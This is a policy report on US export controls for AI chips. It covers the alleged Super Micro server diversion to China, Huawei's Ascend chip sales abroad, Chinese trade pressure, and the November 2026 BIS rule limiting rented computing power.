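If Company-1 was based in Thailand, its orders, as declared, needed no American licence at the time, so BIS would not have reviewed them in advance. Prosecutors say the exports were illegal because the defendants knew the servers were going to China and nobody had a licence to send them there.

The $2.5 billion is the total that Company-1 spent in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a separate figure of at least $510 million for servers that they say reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Those were the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline, which may explain the rush.

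Company-1's purchases from Super Micro grew very quickly. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reported that Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, bringing it $99.7 million in revenue. That fiscal year ended in June 2024, so about $2.4 billion of the alleged purchases must have come in the following 18 months. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that Company-1 supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

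### Inspections of a warehouse

Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve sales of restricted servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives gave them false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers, which had already gone to China. Super Micro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. A Commerce Department officer inspected servers there in December, and Sun allegedly helped prepare the replicas and made false statements to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

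If an inspector expects to find servers in boxes, a replica only has to look right. But it could not run a program or respond to a query over a network, which is one argument for electronic location checks. Warehouse cameras had filmed the preparations for the December deception, and prosecutors brought charges three months later.

### The defendants and Super Micro

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

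Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion took place, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. No court has ruled on the charges against them.

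Super Micro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has called the company a victim. In August 2026, the company announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers.

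Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, gives a reason for caution about that finding. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company was evading the controls, even though the alleged scheme was already under way. Authorities in Taiwan have also been investigating and detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July 2026.

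Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*.

### The alleged Bangkok buyer

Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON in May 2026, citing unnamed sources who also said that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denied any business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*). OBON's chief executive denied that the firm took part in smuggling (HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*). American authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing when the reports appeared (Quartz,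 2026).

OBON is a computer wholesaler founded in 2018 with registered capital of 100 million baht, or about $3 million. The newspaper Thairath reported that it helped establish Siam AI, the first Thai company that Nvidia appointed an official cloud partner. It had planned to install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. If OBON was Company-1, it bought servers worth roughly 800 times its registered capital. Trading firms can trade goods worth far more than their capital by borrowing or taking deposits, but a supplier would still have had reason to ask who was paying.

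Thailand's clearest public position came in November 2026, when Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, promised closer checks on data centres that buy advanced chips from abroad, and action against any that send the chips on to other countries. She was discussing the new American licence rule, not OBON. According to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, Thailand has more than 60 data centres in operation and about 30 under construction, so it also wants the chips to keep arriving.

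### Checking a purchase against the electricity supply

AI servers use so much electricity that a supplier can estimate whether a customer has anywhere to run them. American officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre capacity its purchases required, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

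A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Nvidia rates its own eight-processor H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and the newer B200 version at about 14.3. The H100 servers that went from India to Russia cost about $270,000 each. For newer servers, the table uses $407,000, the average value of those seized in Malaysia in October 2026, although customs has not said which chips they held. The calculation assumes that cooling and other equipment add 25 percent.

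| | If all were H100 servers | If all were B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $270,000 | $407,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | 9,260 | 6,140 |
| Maximum power per server | 10.2 kW | 14.3 kW |
| Power for the servers | 94 MW | 88 MW |
| Power including cooling | 118 MW | 110 MW |

The two results are close because the newer servers cost more and use more power. A customer's total spending is therefore enough for a reasonable estimate of power use, even if the server model is unknown.

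For comparison, the Japanese company DataSection has announced a data centre near Bangkok with 587 B200 servers (Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*). On the same assumptions, it would need about 10 megawatts. Company-1 would have needed more than ten sites of that size. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, according to Engadget.

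If Company-1 bought only H100 servers, those servers held about 74,000 chips, roughly one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's default quota for a country.

Nvidia rejected the officials' criticism. A spokesperson said that when a young company in a friendly country plans to expand, the United States should welcome the business and not treat the plan as a warning sign. The company argued that start-ups can use servers as security to raise money, including for data centre space. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

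Nvidia's argument is reasonable for a first order. Data centres take time to build, and a company may want to secure scarce chips before its building is ready. The argument is much less convincing when a customer keeps ordering for 18 months without a site. Servers lose value as newer models appear, so a genuine operator would want to switch them on quickly. A power shortfall gives the seller a good reason to ask for a lease or an electricity contract before shipping more, though it doesn't prove diversion. Ignoring the shortfall could also be legally risky, because the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly.

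The check would miss small orders. In January 2024 a Californian supplier ordered 27 servers that prosecutors say ended up in China. If they were H100 servers, they needed about a third of a megawatt, too little to stand out at an ordinary commercial data centre.

### What American prosecutors can reach

The order for 27 servers comes from the $300 million case over shipments to China through Malaysia and Singapore. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the defendant, Greg Lui, who owns the supplier, EarthMade Computer (U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). He faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and is presumed innocent. Kovar sought comment from Lui and EarthMade for *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026),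 but a call to the company reached only a recorded message.

Lui allegedly deceived manufacturers from outside by giving them false papers about the end users. In the Super Micro case, one of the company's own directors was among those accused of deceiving its compliance team. Better paperwork might have stopped the first kind of fraud, but a director can help a customer answer the compliance team's questions.

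Both cases depend heavily on people and records inside the United States. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, and payments to an American company leave records that prosecutors can demand. Foreign records can also help. For example, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China.

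American prosecutors have much less power over people abroad. American officers arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained at large. The March indictment does not charge Company-1's executives, the other brokers or the Chinese customers. In a separate Florida case, all four defendants lived in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Other governments can prosecute some of the people Washington cannot reach, as Singapore is doing. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China (Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*).

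American investigators can seize chips they can still reach, but a conviction in New York does not bring back servers already in China. In one operation, investigators took more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). The seizure was worth about a tenth as much as the servers that allegedly went to China through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which may shorten their useful life.

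The cases also took a long time to reach charges. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. In Lui's case, 32 months passed between the order for 27 servers and the indictment. Investigators may have been suspicious much earlier, because they need time to gather evidence and may keep a case secret while they do. Even so, Company-1 had allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers before anyone was charged. Epoch AI cites the Super Micro case as evidence of large-scale diversion in its work on the total number of smuggled chips.

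A seller's own checks can work much faster than prosecution. According to prosecutors, three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of supposed customers in Thailand. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that a company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and that a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Prosecutors did not charge the men until March 2026. The allegations remain unproven. One defendant's lawyer declined to comment, and Gerut got no response from the other two.

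Prosecution may therefore do more good by making sellers careful than by catching smugglers. American companies risk large penalties. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, for illegal shipments to China worth half as much. A buyer in Bangkok or a broker in Shanghai has less to fear from an American court. The Trump administration has asked Congress for 1,077 export control positions, which Gerut says would double the workforce. More investigators could shorten the delays, but they would still need foreign governments' help to arrest people abroad.

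## Chinese chips and Chinese pressure on third countries

A government can hedge between the United States and China on AI chips only if it can buy them from both. The main Chinese seller is Huawei, which leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China itself.

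### Malaysia's announcement and retreat

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, said the country would be the first to run servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale". She said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, but not whether a unit was a chip or a server. The government distanced itself from the statement a day later, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

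On 21 May Malaysia's trade ministry said that a private company, Skyvast, was running the project, not the government. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* reported that, according to Teo's speech, the first version ran on just eight Ascend processors. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, reported that Huawei had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Both reports can be right only if somebody supplied the eight processors without selling them there.

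### The American warning about Ascend chips

Six days before Teo's speech, BIS had warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The legal argument has three steps:

1. Chinese companies probably design their advanced chips with American software, or have them made on equipment that depends on American technology. The foreign direct product rule then covers the chips.
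2. Sending the design to the factory, or the finished chip back to the designer, probably needed an American licence. Without one, somebody broke the law before the chip ever went on sale.
3. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service a covered item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that a licence had been required. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge, so a company that has read the guidance will find it hard to claim it did not know. BIS told buyers to ask their suppliers for proof of the licences, and made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it.

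The Commerce Department's first press statement went further and said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. The Japan Times reported that within a week the department had changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The new wording is more accurate, because a user who knows of no violation does not break General Prohibition 10. But under the guidance, users still risked fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. China's commerce ministry complained that the substance had not changed, according to CGTN (2025). Two days later the ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American restrictions on Huawei's chips (*Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei’s AI chips*).

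In principle, a Malaysian data centre could face American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese legal action for refusing them on American grounds. The American threat is worse for a company that also buys from Nvidia, because it could lose access to American chips. A company that already relies on Chinese hardware has less to lose. The American guidance therefore discourages mixing suppliers more than switching to Huawei altogether.

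### What Huawei has offered

Malaysia returned to Huawei in 2026. By September the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million) state computing project, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* (The Business Times). The sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. The purchase would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

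On 18 November the United States offered $50 million towards the same project, about a tenth of its cost. The White House said an American consortium would build the system (Stan, 2026, *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*), but Malaysia's communications regulator said only that American companies might take part and that Malaysia would decide on the design and purchases (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). Under the regulator's account, Malaysia could still choose Huawei as a supplier.

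In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres in Egypt. According to 최's Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*, 1,408 of the chips would be from the newer Ascend 950 series and would train models. The other 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, would run finished models. The data centres were for military and surveillance use, and Huawei promised to finish them within 12 months. The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*).

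Huawei has also sought customers in the Gulf. It planned to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026). *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei began renting Ascend 950 computing power to customers outside China on 30 November, but does not give the capacity. Renting lets Huawei serve foreign customers without shipping them chips.

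### What Huawei can spare

Huawei aimed to make roughly 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, its chip for running models, in 2026. In *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Tom's Hardware expected even that to fall short of demand. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT, a related chip with faster memory, in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is 80 times as many as Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing a component shortage.

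The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Both versions of the 950 perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half the H100's 15,800. That is still well above the 4,800 threshold, so BIS's guidance can apply to the chips even though it does not name them.

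At that rate, Huawei's bid in Egypt amounted to at most about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single buyer could have received 1,700 in a year without a licence. Matching the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025 would take about 207,000 Ascend 950s, more than a quarter of the number of 950PRs that Huawei hoped to make in 2026.

In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plans for a full international expansion because it could not satisfy demand in China, according to a transcript published by Huawei (2026). He said Huawei was supplying several countries with strong demand, but the volume was "quite limited".

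Exports also have a drawback for China. Leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models, so each Ascend chip sent abroad leaves them more dependent on hardware that the United States restricts.

### Do strict controls drive buyers to Huawei?

Nvidia has warned that Chinese products will fill the gap if Washington limits sales of American chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. Fortune (2025) suggested that Washington's moves could force buyers to choose between Nvidia and Huawei. American officials share part of Nvidia's worry and want other countries to use American AI hardware so that China does not come to dominate data centres as it did telecommunications.

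Advocates of strict controls reply that China has few chips to spare, and Huawei's production figures support this claim. If the United States refuses to sell chips to a country, that country cannot get tens of thousands of comparable ones from Huawei at short notice. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment when it had to choose between American and Chinese technology.

The countries that Huawei courted also fit the argument poorly. When Malaysia leaned towards the 910C in September 2026, its ordinary buyers still needed no American licence for Nvidia's chips. The government said it wanted to keep classified and personal data out of reach of foreign laws. Huawei also wanted to sell in South Korea, an American ally with easy access to Nvidia hardware. The 2025 episode is harder to interpret, because Skyvast and Huawei were presumably preparing their project while the Diffusion Rule's quotas were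 still due to take effect. Malaysia may also have expected new restrictions in 2026.

Egypt is a better example for Nvidia's side, because advanced chips sent there have needed an American licence since 2023. But Huawei's bid prompted Washington to prepare a rival one, which gave Egypt bargaining power before it had bought any Huawei chips. Malaysia may have gained some too. It got its American offer two months after Bloomberg reported Malaysia's interest in Huawei, although the timing alone does not prove that the interest caused the offer.

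SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that manufactures Huawei's 950PR, wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. If it succeeds, Huawei could supply a mid-sized country's government without leaving Chinese customers short. Strict controls would then carry a greater risk of losing that buyer to Huawei.

### Trade warnings and rare earths

Beijing can also pressure third countries through the goods they already buy from China. In April 2025, while many governments were negotiating over American tariffs, China's commerce ministry warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a deal at China's expense.

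That warning is credible because China refines most of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and many electronic parts. China banned rare earth exports to the United States during the 2025 tariff dispute, then lifted the ban after a truce in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). Separately, since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a licence to ship seven rare earths and related magnets to any country.

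In October 2025 China announced a rule that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For example, a factory in Malaysia could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to Japan. China suspended the rule in November 2025, before this licensing requirement took effect.

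### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controlling exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including large models, chip designs and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted 14 bans and 26 licence requirements among the 40.

The draft covers the core technology of the largest models. Reported thresholds include 2 trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten, and training with 10²⁶ operations, a figure the Diffusion Rule also used for model weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of the relevant size.

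The effect on a foreign user would depend on where the model runs:

- A company that uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would need no Chinese licence.
- A company could keep using weights that the developer had already published.
- If a Chinese developer installed a covered, unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers, that would count as an export and could need a licence.
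- If the developer used its own data centre abroad, it could qualify for automatic licensing.

These terms favour data centres that Chinese companies own and run. They would suit a government that just wants cheap AI services, but not one like Malaysia's, which wants to control its own system. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that exports involving open-source development would also get automatic licensing.

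Users of free Chinese models still could not be sure of getting later versions. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) raised this concern for Indian companies, many of which could build products on a model and then find its successor unavailable.

| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets | In force since April 2025 |
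| Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 November 2026; exporters need to check for an extension |
| Registration before exporting any of the 40 technologies | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Bans and licence requirements for those technologies | Proposed; public comment was due to end on 15 November 2026 |

### What a country could gain or lose

AI chips are a small part of most countries' trade with the United States or China. Vietnam sold the United States $123 billion more in goods than it bought in 2024, according to BritCham Singapore's *Trump strikes deals on trade, critical minerals in South-east Asia*, so its exports there were worth at least that much. An extra percentage point of tariff on that amount comes to $1.23 billion a year, two and a half times the budget of Malaysia's state computing project. Vietnam could therefore lose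 far more through American tariffs than it saved by choosing Huawei chips. But many Vietnamese factories depend on Chinese parts, so siding openly with Washington could also be expensive.

Malaysia has large American and Chinese investments at stake. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved about 60 billion ringgit of American investment and 38 billion of Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). It has also sought help from both countries with rare earths. In October 2025 it signed a minerals agreement with the United States, while its sovereign wealth fund was expected to build a refinery with a Chinese company (The Irish Times' *Trump signs number of trade deals with southeast Asian countries* (2025)). Beijing could withhold the technology for such a refinery, because its export catalogue already covers rare-earth processing.

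Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wants to keep Malaysia's relationships with both the United States and China. Malaysia has joined a China-led AI organisation, and Anwar said in November 2026 that it was open to joining Pax Silica too, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). He promised to enforce the American conditions on chips without blocking Chinese data centres. That will be difficult because about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

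## Rented computing power and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia sends its data to another company's servers and downloads the trained model. For years, American export law appeared to allow such rentals on any scale. In November 2026, BIS restricted them worldwide in the same rule that singled out five countries for diversion risk.

### Training on another company's chips

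A developer needs the chips only while the model is training. What it keeps afterwards is a file of weights, so renting can serve almost as well as owning:

1. A cloud company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and installs them in a data centre outside China.
2. The Chinese developer sends its training program and data to the servers, over a network or on disks.
3. The servers run the program for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as they go.
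4. The developer copies the finished weights home. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Only the first step involves a controlled American product, and in much of Southeast Asia the buyer needed no licence for it. BIS advised in 2009 that the rental itself falls outside the EAR and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

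Renting grew after the headquarters rule of 2023 stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign offices. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to China. The article suggests that smugglers took some of the chips too, but adds that a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle what it could apparently rent lawfully.

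### Known rentals

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia's trade ministry looked into the matter and found no illegal trade in AI chips, which is unsurprising because renting a server is not a trade in chips.

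The Chinese start-up in Indonesia rented more computing power, using 2,304 Blackwell chips. Indosat bought them only after a customer had been found. The timing matters in the legal dispute over past rentals because it bears on whether somebody bought the chips for a Chinese company.

Chinese companies have also rented computing power in countries that the United States counts as close allies. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology group Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka. The operator was DataSection, the Japanese company that has also announced a data centre near Bangkok. It had reportedly set aside most of its roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips for Tencent. Ordinary buyers in Japan still don't need a licence for these chips.

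ByteDance's planned lease from the Singaporean company Aolani has not gone ahead so far. Two people described the plan to the Financial Times, in the story that CNA republished. A data centre complex with ties to ByteDance is under construction at Pecém, in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará.

### How much computing power is rented

Nobody publishes a total, but the Malaysian, Indonesian and Japanese cases come to about 20,000 chips if each Malaysian server held eight and Tencent used all of DataSection's chips. This figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate because it includes only contracts that reporters learned about.

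A rough estimate for Malaysia gives a larger figure. The country reportedly imported $11.35 billion of GPUs between January 2024 and April 2025, enough for about 264,000 chips at the $43,000 each that Indosat paid. According to industry estimates, about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If half of the chips did too, Chinese customers would have had access to about 130,000.

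That could be far too high or far too low. Data centres that serve Chinese customers also store videos and run shopping sites, which takes ordinary servers, so their share of AI chips may be well below half. Some of the imported chips may have left the country again. The import figures are rough and stop before the large purchases of late 2025 and 2026. Chips rented in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Japan are missing.

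Even an accurate count of chips would not show how much the rentals helped China's leading developers. A company gains less from using 10,000 chips to answer customers' questions in Jakarta than from using them to train its next model.

### A rule from the Treasury

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the restrictions on 15 November 2026 and released the text the next day. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules. The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government had been split over whether to issue this one.

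John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step in closing gaps that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change the text, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

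### Licences for five countries

A seller now needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers sales within each country, so a Singaporean dealer needs a licence to resell an H100 server to another firm in Singapore.

The seller does not need a licence if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Instead, the seller has to send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, the report covers everyone involved in the sale and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with much less delay than a nearby Malaysian competitor. The exemption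 may not be secure, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions that the president has recently talked of possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, without saying how they would work.

BIS will decide the other applications case by case. Besides American security interests, it will consider how well the destination country controls its own exports and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what its government does, which gives Washington the kind of leverage it had over the neutrals in the 1980s. The stated policy for an ordinary buyer in Saudi Arabia is a presumption of approval (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026), so on paper a buyer in Singapore now faces a stricter test than a Saudi one.

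### Why these five

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the official text, says in its summary that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and calls the risk unacceptable in its background section. Neither passage gives separate reasons for each country.

Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are easy to explain, given the fraud charges, the airport seizures and the Super Micro indictment. Indonesia's best-known case is a rental that kept the chips in the country, but there has also been a smuggling inquiry. The Straits Times reported that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and had found server racks but no GPUs. But according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), the police said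 they had received the request and had not yet searched the office.

Brazil's inclusion is surprising because none of the best-documented diversions went through it. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule does not explain why Brazil is included, and the most likely reason is the project at Pecém. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) attributes two reasons to the American government: the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business. It adds that Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips to China.

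None of these reasons is a strong sign of diversion. Many countries are building data centres quickly, and a Huawei cloud business does not show that anyone is sending Nvidia chips to China. Pecém makes more sense as a concern about renting than about diversion, but BIS did not need a country-wide requirement to deal with it. If ByteDance bought the chips itself, the headquarters rule would already require a licence. If a Brazilian company bought them and rented ByteDance more than the new limit, the worldwide part of the November rule would apply. The country licence also gives BIS a chance to ask who the tenant is before the chips arrive, even if the seller does not know.

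India is not on the list, although C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips through it to China. BIS therefore did not choose the countries based on recorded diversions alone. It can add others later.

### The worldwide limit

The second licence requirement applies in every foreign country, Japan and Britain included. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. It makes no difference whether an American company runs the data centre. National Law Review worked out what the limit means in hardware:

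- An H100 scores 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the limit. That is 95 servers of eight chips.
- A B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, scores about 54,000. A rack of 72 scores 72 × 54,000 = 3,888,000. Three racks come to about 11.7 million, so the fourth crosses the limit.

All the known rentals would have been well over it.

| Rental | Chips, at most | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
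|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Malaysia | 2,400, if H100s in servers of eight | 38 million | 3 |
| Start-up in Indonesia | 2,304, if B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Osaka | 15,000, if B200s | 540 million | 45 |

A company could still train a large model within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that calculates equally fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A company renting 757 H100s gets about 18,000 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat that run in five months. Developers now use far more computing power to train their largest models, and a run of that size would take years on 757 H100s.

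The rule adds together the computing power rented from "linked data centres", to stop a Chinese company from staying under the limit by renting a little from each of several sites. Linked data centres are sites on a network that share resources and divide up work as if they were one facility. A digital connection is enough to link two buildings, even without a private cable between them. This makes the limit hard to avoid for training, since chips at different sites have to exchange results constantly to train one model. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each site can serve its own users independently.

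### Checks on customers' customers

The limit applies only if the seller has "knowledge", so a seller might prefer not to ask. To discourage this, BIS expects a seller to collect the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or lacks the information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

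The checks also have to go beyond the data centre's direct customer. Suppose an Australian company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a Chinese bank. The rule applies even though the data centre's own customer is Australian. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would treat the use the same way if the Australian company merely supplied models to the bank. Many software companies have Chinese customers, so this part of the rule could affect businesses that have nothing to do with evasion.

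Data centres with confidentiality agreements may be unable to answer the seller's questions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to the information. Most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements, so they would have to renegotiate them or go without new chips.

The licence requirement also covers the chips after the sale. If a data centre that served Korean customers later rents the same chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within the country, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence. This applies even to an owner that had no part in the original import.

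The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that never leave the country are not exports. Under National Law Review's interpretation, a Chinese company can still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia. American investigators could at least demand the operator's records there, but the computing power would be just as useful for training a model.

### The exception for recommender systems

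Data centres may still supply any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. Such systems suggest products in online shops or choose the next video in an app, and BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's video feed appears to qualify, but a chatbot would not, because the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

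The exception covers chips only while the customer uses them exclusively for recommendations, which is difficult to check because the same chips can also train generative models. An operator could switch a server from ranking videos to training a chatbot by loading different software, and an inspector counting serial numbers would not notice. Somebody would therefore have to monitor what the programs are doing. The distinction could decide how much computing power ByteDance may rent, because the company runs recommender systems and also develops generative models.

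### Old contracts and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions".

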